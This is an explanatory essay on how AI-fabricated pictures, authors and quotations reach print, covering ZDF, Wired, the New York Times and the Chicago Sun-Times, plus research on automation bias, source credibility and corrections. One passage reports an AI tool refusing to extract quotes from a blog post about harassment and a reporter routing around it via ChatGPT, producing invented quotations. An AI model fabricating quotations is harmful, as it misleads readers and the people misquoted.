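Each newsroom wanted a picture it could not easily get from the available material. Television needs something on screen for every sentence of narration, and a camera is rarely present when officers separate a family. A video generator can produce a scene that matches the script exactly. MS NOW needed a clear face, but the real portrait was blurry. AI pictures are most useful to editors when good real pictures are scarce, and that scarcity also leaves editors with less to compare them against.

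Deadlines are a less certain cause. *heute journal* had two days between the broadcasts, but ZDF has not said when anyone asked for the changes or how long the editors had to review them. The Oregon Journalism Project published three days after interviewing Fai and nine days after an event that a television station had recorded, so it had time to find the recording, even if its reporter was busy with other stories.

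The better-documented problem is that newsrooms rely on checks that others have supposedly made. Lookout Eugene-Springfield relied on the Oregon Journalism Project, which relied on a campaign supporter. Axios also took its pictures from the Oregon Journalism Project, so all three newsrooms depended on one supplied video.

Much of the news comes from outside the newsroom that publishes it. Lewis, Williams and Franklin (2008), in *A Compromised Fourth Estate?*, studied 2,207 domestic news items in five British national newspapers and 402 broadcast items. About 60% of the newspaper items and a third of the broadcast items came wholly or mainly from news agencies or public relations material. Agencies such as AFP and Reuters sell the same reports to many outlets, which generally publish them without repeating the reporting, so one agency error can appear in hundreds of places at once. The study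 covers text from before AI images were common, so it doesn't measure how often fabricated pictures spread this way.

Outlets also follow one another. In *News at Work*, Boczkowski (2010) described journalists in Buenos Aires who monitored competitors' websites throughout the day, and found that the leading newspapers' choice of stories grew more alike. Editors may feel that they need a picture their rivals are already using, and that it is safe to run. MS NOW, the Daily Mail and International Business Times may each have found Pretti's portrait on social media, and nobody has shown that they copied it from one another.

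The same reliance can weaken checks inside a single newsroom. Suppose a correspondent and an editor would each catch 80% of fakes if they worked alone. If both check properly and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of fakes get past them. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and catches only 30%, then 49% get through, compared with the 20% that one careful person would miss. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how adding another approval can let more fakes through if it leaves everyone less sure whose job the check is.

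ZDF's case fits this pattern but does not prove it. The broadcaster blamed both the author and the editors, which suggests that at least two people could have stopped the clips. Nothing it has published identifies anyone whose job was to establish where the pictures came from. In Oregon, the newsrooms had each left that check to somebody else, and readers ended up doing it.

### ZDF's reforms

ZDF's leaders apologised to its television council, which oversees the broadcaster, and presented a reform plan. At the meeting, the council re-elected ZDF's director, Norbert Himmler, with 48 of 53 votes. Bettina Schausten, the editor-in-chief, said of the failure, "It could have been easily avoided, and that’s why it’s so frustrating", according to *Himmler Re‑elected as ZDF Director Amid AI‑Video Scandal, Vows Comprehensive Verification Overhaul*, a report from the local German news site osna.fm.

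ZDF's plan includes staff training on AI and picture verification, a binding ranking of sources for outside material, and a revised approval process. ZDF also promised to be more open about its mistakes. Particle.news' *ZDF Unveils Five-Point Plan After AI Imagery Failures in ‘heute journal’* lists a stronger internal early-warning system and more use of footage that ZDF shoots itself as well. A second Particle.news summary, *ZDF Re-Elects Norbert Himmler as Intendant With Strong Council Vote*, says that staff must document the origin of every video frame.

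The documentation requirement is the most promising measure, because it would apply to both clips. Anyone documenting the origin of the Florida footage would have had to find out that it dated from 2022. Training people to recognise AI images would not have helped with that clip, which was not AI-generated, and editors should notice the Sora watermark on the other one without training, although training might help with better fakes. ZDF would need fewer internet clips if it filmed more of its own material, but it cannot send a crew to every immigration raid.

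At the meeting, Nathanael Liminski, the media minister of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, proposed a stricter standard under which images without "authentic originals" should not appear in the news. That would have kept out the Sora clip, but the Florida clip had an authentic original and would have passed unless someone also checked its date. Applied strictly, the standard could also exclude genuine footage from places where witnesses are afraid to identify themselves or hand over their files.

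The published summaries don't include who must confirm a clip's origin or whether an editor can still broadcast it if that part of the record is blank. Unless both are settled, staff could enter "internet" as the source and send the report for approval, much as they could before.

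## How invented authors and quotations get into print

An editor who doubts a picture can look for the original photograph or video, but invented text usually has no original, so the editor has to check whether the writer exists and whether the people quoted said those words. Such text has reached readers in at least three ways: someone posing as a freelance journalist sells it to an editor, a reporter's own AI tool produces it, or a newspaper buys it from a supplier and prints it without reading it.

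### Margaux Blanchard

In May 2025 the American technology magazine Wired published a feature about couples who married inside video games such as Minecraft. The byline was Margaux Blanchard, but no journalist of that name appears to exist. In *Wired and Business Insider remove 'AI-written' freelance articles*, an investigation for the British trade publication Press Gazette, Tobitt (2025) found that at least six outlets had run articles under the name since April. Most of the articles quoted people Tobitt could not trace, such as a supposedly well-known online Chicago wedding officiant in the Wired feature.

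Wired's editor received a pitch that suited the magazine perfectly from a writer who answered notes "promptly and amicably", according to the magazine's own account, which Tobitt quotes at length in *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*. The article did not get a proper fact-check or a second edit by someone more senior, although Wired says first-time contributors should generally get both. A fact-checker would normally have tried to phone the officiant in the article.

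After publication, the writer could not give Wired enough information for its payments system and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. A suspicious editor put the article through two AI detectors, and both rated it as probably written by a human. Wired decided it was an AI fabrication only after looking closely at the details and exchanging more emails with the writer.

Wired removed the feature about two weeks after publishing it, saying only that it did not meet the magazine's editorial standards. It gave the real reason in August, after Press Gazette had exposed Blanchard. In the meantime, Blanchard was using published articles as credentials. Blanchard sent an example of earlier work to Jacob Furedi, the editor of a new reportage magazine called Dispatch, and pitched a story from Gravemont, supposedly a former mining town in Colorado where people trained in death investigation. Furedi could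 find no such town. He asked for the public records requests Blanchard claimed to have made, got no answer on that point, and alerted Press Gazette. Another editor who had rejected Blanchard said he might have been fooled if he had already seen the name in well-known publications. A clearer note from Wired in May would have given such editors a warning to find when they searched for Blanchard's name.

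Business Insider had published two personal essays by Blanchard in April, and took them down within hours of Press Gazette's enquiry. It then reviewed other contributors and removed 38 essays in all. Editor-in-chief Jamie Heller cited concerns about the authors' "identity or veracity" in a staff memo, which Roush (2025) reproduced in *Business Insider EIC*. Business Insider told readers in a single sentence that each essay "didn't meet Business Insider's standards".

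The Daily Beast's *Top News Site Deletes Dozens of Articles After AI Scam Probe* describes signs the editors could have noticed. One author, "Tim Stevensen", had two daughters and a son in one essay but wrote of his "sons" four months later. A photograph presented as him with his daughters showed a different man, who had written about his stepdaughters for a British newspaper. A reverse image search exposed the photograph. The contradictions appear only when someone reads several essays by the same author together, which an editor handling one at a time has little reason to do. It is unclear how much these authors used AI.

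### The invoice in Mississippi

On 7 April 2026 the Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit news outlet, published an opinion column about the gig economy. Kevin Edwards, the editor responsible, later told readers that the column "didn't seem out of the ordinary". He grew suspicious when the writer sent an invoice in a different name. He then found that the social media links in the writer's emails were all dead and that another editor had already caught the same person. The writer's portrait was also AI-generated. Edwards went through other recent submissions, found a batch of AI-written columns by fake authors, and pulled three columns he had planned to publish.

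Edwards explained the mistake far better than Wired did at first. He said AI had written the column, took the blame and listed the signs he had missed. But he did not name the supposed author, so another editor could not search for it. On the column's own page, the outlet said only that the piece "did not meet MFP's standards", according to *AI in journalism*, Press Gazette's running list of such cases (Tobitt, 2026).

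The outlet promised AI training, higher writing standards and more recruitment through local networks. Higher standards will do little to keep out AI fabrications, because the software writes fluently. Local recruitment is more promising, because an invented author is harder to pass off when someone on the staff is expected to have met the writer.

Payment details exposed both writers because an accounts department asks for facts about a real person, which a chatbot cannot supply. But payment checks catch fake writers only by luck. Two of Blanchard's other publishers paid without noticing. The journal Science paid £1,000 to someone impersonating Caroline Williams, a real British journalist, and its editors found out three months later when they saw her warnings online. Writers who want influence may not ask for money. "Daniel Robson", an apparently AI-generated persona whose articles often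 defended the Moroccan state, wrote for the Ottawa Citizen unpaid.

### The words Pierre Poilievre never said

On 14 April 2026 The New York Times published an invented quotation from Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party. In the quotation, supposedly from a speech in March, he called members of parliament who had switched parties "turncoats" and told them to resign and run again in by-elections. The newspaper explained in an editors' note, reproduced by Willison (2026), that the remark was a summary of his views that "A.I. rendered as a quotation".

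The Times's editors received the quotation from the newspaper's own Canada bureau chief, Matina Stevis-Gridneff, with a named speaker and an occasion. It also sounded like something a Conservative leader might say about politicians who had joined the Liberals. A summary inside quotation marks looks the same as a real quotation, so an editor would have needed the recording or transcript to tell the difference. The Times has not said whether anyone asked for one.

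The mistake also changed what Poilievre was proposing. In the April speech that the corrected article quotes, he said constituents should be able to petition to remove a member who switches parties. In the invented version, he called on such members to resign at once.

A reader called Iris questioned the quotation on the social network Bluesky the day after publication, according to Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, a repost of an article from the Canadian magazine The Walrus. By then the Times had printed the quotation on page A7, and it stayed online until 1 May, as Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* noted. In its correction, the Times explained AI's part in the error, said the reporter should have checked, and replaced the invented words with real ones. The newspaper later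 emailed its freelancers a reminder of its AI rules, which Pugliese linked to the Poilievre case in *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I*. However, the Times called the reminder "periodic", and a bureau chief, not a freelancer, had made the mistake.

Benj Edwards, who covered AI for the technology site Ars Technica, has given a fuller account of how a paraphrase can turn into a quotation. He was working while ill and tried to use a tool to extract exact passages from a blog post by the software engineer Scott Shambaugh. The tool refused because the post described harassment, so he pasted the post into ChatGPT to find out why. He ended up with paraphrases in his notes and used them as quotations in an article without going back to the blog. Ars Technica retracted the article, as 404 Media reported in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated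 Article*. It also fired Edwards and has since banned staff from using AI to extract or summarise anything they attribute to a named source.

### The summer reading list

On Sunday 18 May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times came with "Heat Index", a 64-page guide to summer activities, according to Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*. Ten of the fifteen books on its reading list did not exist, but they were credited to real authors, which made them more believable. 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* described one of them, *Tidewater*, which the list presented as Isabel Allende's first climate fiction novel. CBS News confirmed that the last five titles, including Ian McEwan's *Atonement*, were genuine.

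No editor at the Sun-Times had seen the list. The newspaper had licensed the guide from King Features, a Hearst company that sells comics, columns and special sections. Victor Lim, a spokesman for the newspaper's owner, said in 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* that it had never reviewed such inserts, because "we falsely made the assumption there would be an editorial process". King Features banned AI-written material, but the freelance writer, Marco Buscaglia, had not disclosed using it. In the Associated Press report *Fictional fiction*, Bauder (2025) could not establish who at King Features was supposed to edit his work.

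Everyone involved had time to look up the guide's fifteen titles. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Buscaglia assembled the guide in February, about three months before the Inquirer itself printed it on 15 May. Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025) noted that the Sun-Times had just lost 20% of its editorial staff. That may have made every kind of checking harder, but the newspaper had not reviewed these inserts before the cuts either.

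Readers spotted the invented books, and the list spread on social media. The Sun-Times removed the guide from its electronic edition and did not charge subscribers for the issue. It also promised to label licensed content and hold it to the newspaper's own standards, according to PRNEWS's *News Outlets Respond to AI-Generated Summer Reading List Insert*. A label would have shown readers that the newsroom had not written the list, but somebody would still have had to look up the books to remove the invented ones.

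### Why fluent text gets past an editor

Editors expect a writer to have done the reporting and made some mistakes, such as a misspelt name, a muddled date or a point buried in the ninth paragraph. They check clumsy passages most closely, which makes sense with human writers because careless prose often goes with careless facts. But a language model produces likely sequences of words whether or not they describe anything real. It gives an invented wedding officiant a plausible age, city and career, in sentences as clean as those about a real one. Good prose is therefore much weaker evidence than it used to be that someone did the reporting.

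Editors also send questions back to the writer, and a fake writer can generate answers instead of checking notes or making another phone call. One magazine editor turned Blanchard down but tried to help by describing a hypothetical example of the kind of source the story needed. Blanchard replied with a new reporting plan that included an interview with the hypothetical source.

Editing can make a fake more convincing. The real Caroline Williams called the draft her impersonator had sent to Science "dry, clunky and badly written", but several rounds of editing made it publishable. Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, accepted "Robson" partly because other Canadian outlets had published him, which its editor, Les Perreaux, called "a form of trust cascade in which publication itself becomes a credential". The magazine then spent nearly a month editing his article and found his cooperation reassuring.

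Writers deceived editors with invented material long before chatbots. In the 1990s Stephen Glass made up people and events for The New Republic and gave its fact-checkers forged notes. This took effort, and for one story he even built a website for a company that did not exist. AI has made invention so easy that one person can send tailored pitches to dozens of editors.

Many editors catch AI-written submissions. Furedi thought at once that the Gravemont pitch sounded like ChatGPT, and a Toronto magazine, The Grind, delayed an issue after finding seven commissioned articles that its editors strongly suspected were AI-written. Some editors say AI-written pitches are easy to recognise, but they would not know about any they had missed.

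### Evidence on over-reliance

Psychologists use the term automation bias for people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task. All of them had gauges that were always right, and half also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to point out, while students without it noticed 97% of those events. Students with the aid also followed its advice about 65% of the time when the gauges contradicted it.

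*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023), an experiment with management consultants, comes closer to the situation of reporters using a chatbot than the study of students in a simulator does. In one task, a business case, the spreadsheet suggested one answer and a careful reading of the interview notes suggested another. The researchers chose it because GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, tended to get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used it. The consultants were professionals judging fluent prose, and like Benj Edwards, they had the correct information in front of them. The experiment measures the harm when a tool is wrong, not how often tools are wrong, and today's models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 did.

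Editors at the technology site CNET outlined 77 short articles about personal finance, used AI to draft them, then expanded and edited the drafts. After critics found errors in one, CNET audited all of them and corrected 41, or 53%. Its editor-in-chief said that only a few needed substantial correction and that others had minor faults, such as incomplete company names. CNET did not do the same audit on human-written articles, so some of those faults might have occurred without AI.

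The Dutch journalist Menno van den Bos found fabricated quotations in 15 (28%) of the 53 blog posts by Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC, according to CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026). Vandermeersch had unusually good reason to know better, since his job was to study journalism's future for the publisher Mediahuis. He said he had worked from AI summaries, "trusting they were accurate". That trust explains only part of what he did, because by his own account he had noticed invented quotations in two posts late in 2025 and left them uncorrected.

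### Why a list of cases gives no rate

By mid-October 2026 Tobitt's list had 33 entries: 21 from 2026, ten from 2025, none from 2024 and two from 2023. They range from invented experts, including an art therapist quoted more than 30 times, to a chatbot's reply that Bristol Live left at the end of a Facebook post. The apparent steep rise partly reflects when Press Gazette went looking for cases. Tobitt's April 2026 version had only six cases from 2025, and she later added four more from that year. The lack of entries from 2024 is also misleading, because the earliest of the essays Business Insider removed dates from April of that year.

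The entries also differ in kind. The Wall Street Journal defended a column that the investor Stanley Druckenmiller had written with AI, while the Financial Times put a disclaimer on one that a Harvard professor had used AI to shorten. Neither column was a fabrication, because both authors were real and stood by their arguments. The unit of counting varies too. OECD's *Major Publications Retract AI-Generated Articles by Fake Journalist* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, treats Blanchard's articles in at least six outlets as one event, whereas Tobitt gives Business Insider's 38 essays a separate entry.

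The list can't be used to calculate a rate of fabrication, because it leaves out fabrications nobody has noticed and the total number of articles published. Business Insider publishes about 70,000 articles a year, so the essays it removed made up roughly 0.04% of its output over the period. All of them were personal essays, and their share of that category would be much higher, but the company has not said how many personal essays it ran.

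For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell and colleagues (2025) ran 186,000 articles from about 1,500 newspapers through an AI detector rather than relying on exposed cases. The detector classed around 9% of the articles as partly or wholly AI-generated. That figure doesn't measure fabrication, because an honest reporter may use AI to tidy up a true story. To estimate how often newspapers print invented people and quotations, researchers would have to contact the people quoted in a random sample of articles.

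## What a trusted source adds to a false claim's credibility and reach

Readers can reasonably trust a quotation in a newspaper that prints true items far more often than false ones. An endorsement can also bring a claim to more people, though they may not believe it.

### What an endorsement is worth

Suppose an outlet receives 1,000 striking items, of which 200 are true and 800 false. It publishes 60% of the true items (120) and 5% of the false ones (40). A reader who knows this should be 75% confident in anything the outlet publishes, since 120 of the 160 published items are true. If an anonymous account posted the same item without checking it, the reader should be only 20% confident in it.

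Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer. It uses odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after publication = odds before × (share of true items published ÷ share of false items published)

The odds that an item is true start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. The outlet is 12 times as likely to publish a true item as a false one, so publication raises the odds to 3, a probability of 75%. An outlet that published only 6% of true items and 0.5% of false ones would also multiply the odds by 12, because the value of an endorsement depends on how well the outlet separates true items from false ones, not on how much it publishes.

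If the outlet's checks then lapse and it publishes 30% of the false items, its endorsement only doubles the odds, to 0.5, and the right level of belief is 33%. But readers who haven't noticed the change still multiply the odds by 12 and reach 75%. They are reasoning correctly from outdated information about the outlet. Viewers of ZDF's *heute journal* may have been in this position when it broadcast the Sora clip.

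Published items can also become less reliable while the checks stay just as good. If AI makes fakes so easy to produce that only 5% of the items offered are true, the original outlet will publish 30 true items and about 48 false ones from every 1,000. Readers' belief in a published item should then fall to 39%.

If a senator is equally likely to share true and false items that suit her party, say 40% of each, her endorsement of one is no evidence that it is true. A reader who thought the item had a 20% chance of being true should still think so after she shares it.

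### Why copies should not count twice

If a second outlet publishes the same item after its own equally good check, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first outlet's, readers can multiply the odds by 12 again. The odds rise to 36 to 1, and belief rises to 97%.

If the second outlet reprints whatever the first one publishes, it would have run the item whether it was true or false. Its endorsement leaves the odds unchanged, so belief should stay at 75%. Partial checking has an intermediate effect. If the second outlet would reprint 90% of the first outlet's true items and 45% of its false ones, its endorsement doubles the odds and raises belief to 86%.

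When both outlets pass on material from one source that nobody has checked, even the first endorsement adds no evidence, and belief should stay at 20%. A reader who counts both as independent checks will still reach 97%. This mistake is easy to make because readers rarely know where an outlet got its material. The flag picture in Oregon was a similar case, in which three newsrooms relied on one video from a campaign supporter.

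### How much sources change belief in experiments

Psychologists often report the size of an effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

Traberg, Harjani and colleagues (2024) found the largest source effect here, in *The persuasive effects of social cues and source effects on misinformation susceptibility*. They showed 790 Americans headlines from fictitious news outlets, with a description and a meter that presented each outlet as high or low in credibility. Participants rated false headlines as much more reliable when they came from the high-credibility outlets (*d* = 1.55). The effect on true headlines was almost as large (*d* = 1.29). Participants were using what they knew about the outlet, which is rational under Bayes' rule.

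In another experiment, with 10,541 people, Traberg and colleagues found that adding the names of real American outlets to false headlines raised perceived reliability only slightly compared with showing no source (*d* = 0.15). The two results are not directly comparable, because the other experiment compared good outlets with bad ones, while this one compared a named outlet with none. Participants also had to rely on their existing opinions of real outlets, which have mixed reputations. The smaller effect is probably a better guide to what an average outlet's logo adds, while the larger one shows how much a source can matter when people are sure it is good or bad.

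Political agreement mattered less than credibility. With the real outlets, people found headlines from a politically similar outlet slightly more reliable than those from a dissimilar one (*d* = 0.19). With the fictitious outlets, similarity had a large effect when the outlet was credible (*d* = 0.80) but no clear effect when it was not credible.

In *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues (2020) asked 87 students in Oslo to rate statements from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). The average rating was 4.36 when the source was an expert institution, 4.06 with no source and 3.73 when the source was a layperson with an irrelevant job. They cite an earlier meta-analysis that found source credibility affected attitudes with a *d* of 0.35 to 0.42.

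In a later experiment, 64 people in Germany rated headlines in mock Facebook posts. Headlines from well-known outlets averaged 3.90, compared with 3.49 for headlines with no source and 3.43 for those from invented outlets. The last two do not differ reliably, even though participants rated the invented outlets as untrustworthy when asked directly. A fabrication that first appears on an obscure site may therefore be rated little worse for it, and a good deal higher once a known outlet picks it up.

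Pictures made no difference in these experiments, but the pictures only illustrated the subject of a statement, such as a pepper beside a headline about food. The result does not show that fabricated pictures are harmless, because an AI fabrication usually appears to be evidence for the claim, as the sharpened picture of Alex Pretti did.

Other people's opinions can also make a false claim more credible. In an experiment with 730 people, Traberg and colleagues told some participants that most earlier participants had found a false headline reliable. These participants rated it more reliable than did people who saw no such figures (*d* = 0.43), and also thought more of the public believed it. In a separate experiment, high numbers of likes had no more effect than low numbers. The researchers did not test whether people discount opinions that all come from one source, but participants' readiness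 to generalise from a small group suggests that many would not.

### Political leaders

Attributing a claim to a politician can make some people more likely to believe it and others less likely. In *Processing political misinformation*, researchers asked Americans to rate true and false statements, some attributed to Donald Trump and some with no source. Trump's name raised belief in the false statements among Republicans who supported him and lowered it among Democrats. It made no difference among Republicans who did not support him.

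Across the sample, the attribution accounted for only about 0.4% of the variation in belief in false statements that other factors left unexplained (a partial eta squared of 0.004). The overall effect was small partly because the attribution raised belief among supporters and lowered it among opponents. If other politicians have the same effect, Senator Durbin's display of the Pretti picture would have made it more credible to his supporters and less credible to his opponents. Researchers would need to test that directly, since a picture may persuade people differently from a sentence.

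There is more research on how leaders affect policy opinions. *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023) describes a large experiment with 24 policy issues and 48 persuasive messages. Americans moved towards the position of their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, but the leader's position did not make them ignore arguments against it, according to MIT's business school (MIT Sloan, 2023).

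Such effects also seem weaker in ordinary news than in artificial experiments. In a study summarised by the political science site PoliSciData, 12,177 Americans read real news articles with or without the references to parties' positions. The references mostly had modest effects. According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party*, another experiment, in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and McKay, 2026), found that clear information about a policy reduced the influence of party positions, but encouraging people to think harder did not measurably reduce it.

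These results apply only loosely to fabrications. A voter can sensibly adopt a party's opinion about tax because it shares her values, but those shared values don't help her judge whether The Daily Telegraph printed a certain front page. The finding about information is still encouraging because it suggests that people rely less on their party when they have better information, though a fabricated picture may itself seem to be that better information.

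### Repetition

People tend to find a claim more believable when they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that a familiar claim is easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. By Bayes' rule, seeing the same video again should not change how much someone believes it, because a fake is just as easy to replay as a genuine recording.

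Ahmed, Bee and colleagues looked for this effect with real deepfakes in *Social Media News Use Amplifies the Illusory Truth Effects of Viral Deepfakes* (2024), a survey of 8,070 people in eight countries, including the United States, China and Indonesia. In one deepfake, Kim Kardashian appeared to say that she manipulates people online for money. People who had seen it before the study were more likely to believe the claim, according to *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe their claims* (2025), a release from NTU Singapore, which ran the survey. The same was true of deepfakes of Mark Zuckerberg, Vladimir Putin and Tom Cruise. The link was stronger among people who got their news mainly from social media, and higher cognitive ability did not protect them.

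Participants reported whether they had seen the videos before, and the researchers did not assign who saw them, so the survey cannot show that earlier viewing caused the belief. People who easily believe such videos may also follow accounts that post them. Someone who found the Kardashian video convincing may be more likely to remember it, and some participants may have wrongly thought they had seen it.

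Experiments avoid these problems when researchers decide which claims each participant sees. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018) showed people actual fake-news headlines formatted as Facebook posts. Seeing a headline once made it seem more accurate later in the same session and a week afterwards, even when it was labelled as contested by fact-checkers. Most people still found the repeated headlines hard to believe.

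Nadarevic and colleagues also varied repetition in their German experiment, where it raised the average rating from 3.48 to 3.73. The effect was about the same whether or not the source was credible. These experiments make it likely that repetition contributes to belief in deepfakes, but because they used text, they cannot show how much of the difference in the eight-country survey is due to repetition.

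Fabrications often circulate for days before a trusted person endorses them, as the Telegraph page did before Ishaq Dar quoted it. Any senator who had already seen the headline would have had two reasons to find it credible, its familiarity and the minister's word, but only the minister's word could have counted as evidence.

### How much of the audience comes from prominent people

The best-known estimate comes from the Reuters Institute's 2020 study *Types, sources, and claims of COVID-19 misinformation*. The study covered 225 claims that fact-checkers had rated false or misleading in the first three months of that year. Politicians, celebrities and other prominent people had made or spread 20% of the claims, but those claims drew 69% of the social media engagement (likes, comments and shares).

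The researchers found engagement figures for only 145 of the claims, of which about 22 (15%) came from prominent people. On average, then, a claim from a prominent person drew more than twelve times as much engagement as one from an ordinary person. But with only about 22 such claims, a few very popular posts could have produced much of the difference. The figures also leave out views, television and private messages, and the sample contained no deepfakes.

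Larger studies of Twitter and Facebook suggest the same. They often use verification as a rough measure of prominence, because Twitter once verified only accounts its staff had selected and checked. *The COVID-19 Infodemic* (2020) examined links to websites with poor records for accuracy. On Twitter, verified accounts were 1.9% of those posting such links but received almost 40% of the retweets. On Facebook, they were 4.5% of those posting the links and received almost 70% of the reshares. Many of the most influential accounts belonged to the unreliable websites themselves, so a verified account was not necessarily trustworthy or run by a politician.

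*One Year of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter* reports that verified accounts made up less than 6% of the accounts posting low-credibility content but received about 34% of its retweets. An earlier version, from 2022, attributed 13.4% of the retweets to one person, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Official bodies can also be prominent sources of false claims. *Too Little, Too Late* (2025), a study of false tweets about the war in Ukraine, found that the Russian foreign ministry's account posted the second-highest number of them.

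However, a large following is neither necessary nor sufficient for spreading unreliable material widely. In *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter*, DeVerna, Aiyappa and colleagues (2022) used two months of data to identify the accounts whose links to unreliable sites had drawn the most retweets. Over the next eight months, ten of these accounts originated over 34% of the retweeted links to such sites. When the researchers removed the ten accounts with the most followers from the data, almost none of this material disappeared. The top spreaders included political parties and famous commentators, but also anonymous political accounts and people with about 14,000 followers.

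*Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) counted the links people shared, not the retweets they received. Of 664,391 registered American voters on Twitter, 2,107 shared 80% of the links to fake-news sites during the 2020 election. These were mostly ordinary people, with an average age of 58, who retweeted by hand. About one in twenty of the voters followed at least one of them, and they supplied almost a quarter of the fake news available to their average follower. People who knew them personally may have trusted them, but the researchers did not measure that.

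Most of this research predates realistic image generators. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) studied 82,076 posts on X that users had flagged as misleading between January 2023 and January 2025. About 7% contained AI-generated material. The accounts behind these posts averaged 596,000 followers, compared with 882,000 for those behind other misleading posts. Yet the AI posts drew about 16% more reposts and 12% more views after the researchers adjusted for followers, topic and other differences.

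An AI fabrication can therefore spread widely without a famous person's help, although accounts with more followers still drew more engagement. The average of 596,000 followers is also large, though a few huge accounts probably raise it.

### Reach is not belief

The AI posts on X spread further even though they seemed less believable. Drolsbach and colleagues had a language model rate each post, and 77% of the AI posts fell in the lowest believability category, compared with 62% of the others. The model's input showed that users had flagged every post, which may have lowered its ratings, and the sample leaves out any fake too convincing for anyone to flag. Still, people share things because they are funny or outrageous, so a repost does not show that the person believed the claim.

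The measurements of prominent people's share therefore show that claims reach more people, but not that more people believe them. They also do not show how much of that reach the prominent person caused, since politicians may pick claims that are already popular. The evidence that a credible source makes a claim more believable comes from the experiments, in which every participant had to look at the headlines, so reach did not vary.

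A false claim's total effect on the public depends on both its credibility and its reach. A fake that convinces one viewer in ten and reaches 10,000 people misleads 1,000 of them. If it convinces only one in a hundred but reaches a million, it misleads 10,000.

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how persuasive posts about COVID-19 vaccines on Facebook were and how many people they reached. Misleading posts that fact-checkers had not flagged, including some from mainstream news outlets, were less persuasive than flagged misinformation but reached far more people, according to MIT Sloan (2024). As a result, the unflagged posts had 46 times as much impact on willingness to be vaccinated, as Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* reported. Much of the unflagged material was factually accurate, so the figure cannot be applied directly to AI fabrications. But a fabrication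 on a main evening news programme also reaches a large audience without a warning from fact-checkers, and a trusted presenter introduces it.

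## How much false belief remains after a warning or correction

People who learn that a claim is false usually believe it less, but the claim often still influences their judgement (the continued influence effect). Fabrications that a trusted person has endorsed may be especially hard to correct. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) found that corrections work less well when the claim came from a credible source, when people had encountered it several times, or when the correction came late. All three conditions may have applied to the Telegraph page by the time Full Fact corrected it.

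Researchers usually study the effect with an invented news story. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes one by Johnson and Seifert about a warehouse fire. Participants first read that careless storage had apparently caused the fire, and later that this was wrong. They still drew on the storage explanation when answering questions about the fire, even if they could remember the correction.

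*Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* explains that measuring how much influence a false claim keeps after a correction takes two comparison groups. One group reads the claim without a correction, and the other never reads the claim. Suppose the first group rates careless storage as the cause at 8 out of 10, the second rates it at 2, and people who read both the claim and the correction rate it at 4. The claim raised ratings by six points, and the correction removed four of them, leaving two. Without the group that never read the claim, researchers couldn't tell how much of the final rating of 4 was due to the claim.

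### Two explanations for continued influence

One explanation for why people keep relying on a false claim after a correction is that the correction leaves a gap in the story. People who follow a news story build a mental picture of what happened, and the false claim often supplies an important part of it, such as the cause of a fire. If the correction only removes that cause, the fire is left unexplained. People find an incomplete story uncomfortable, so they go on using the discredited cause.

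The other explanation is that people take in the correction when they read it but fail to recall it when they later make a judgement. On this view, both the claim and the correction are in memory, but the claim comes to mind automatically, while recalling the correction takes effort.

In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Schaper and Bayen (2026) tested the first explanation with 435 people. Participants read that a waterworks had shut down because a company had dumped toxic chemicals, and then that there was no evidence against the company. A credible journalist or a less credible blogger made each statement. Some participants learned how credible the speaker was just before reading the statement, and others only afterwards.

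A speaker's credibility affected only the people who knew about it in advance. This fits the idea that people judge by the picture of events they built while reading. If the problem were recall, credibility should also have affected the people who learned about it later, because they still knew well before the final questions. Among those who knew in advance, answers to questions partway through the story, which measured their picture of events, accounted for all of the effect of the first speaker's credibility and part of the effect of the corrector's.

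The results are good evidence for the gap explanation, though Hey and colleagues also found some effects it could not explain. The gap and forgetting explanations may both be right. The gap matters most when a false claim explains an event, and forgetting probably matters more as time passes. A true account can fill the gap, but to counter forgetting, corrections need to be more memorable or repeated.

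### How much corrections help on average

*Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) combined 52 results from 6,878 people. Corrections had a large effect on belief (*d* = 1.14 to 1.33), but much of the false belief remained (*d* = 0.75 to 1.06).

Walter and Tukachinsky combined 32 studies of 6,527 people and found that much less false belief remained after a correction. The correlation was 0.05, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.1 and only just distinguishable from zero. Both analyses found that corrections usually leave some false belief, but their estimates of how much differ greatly.

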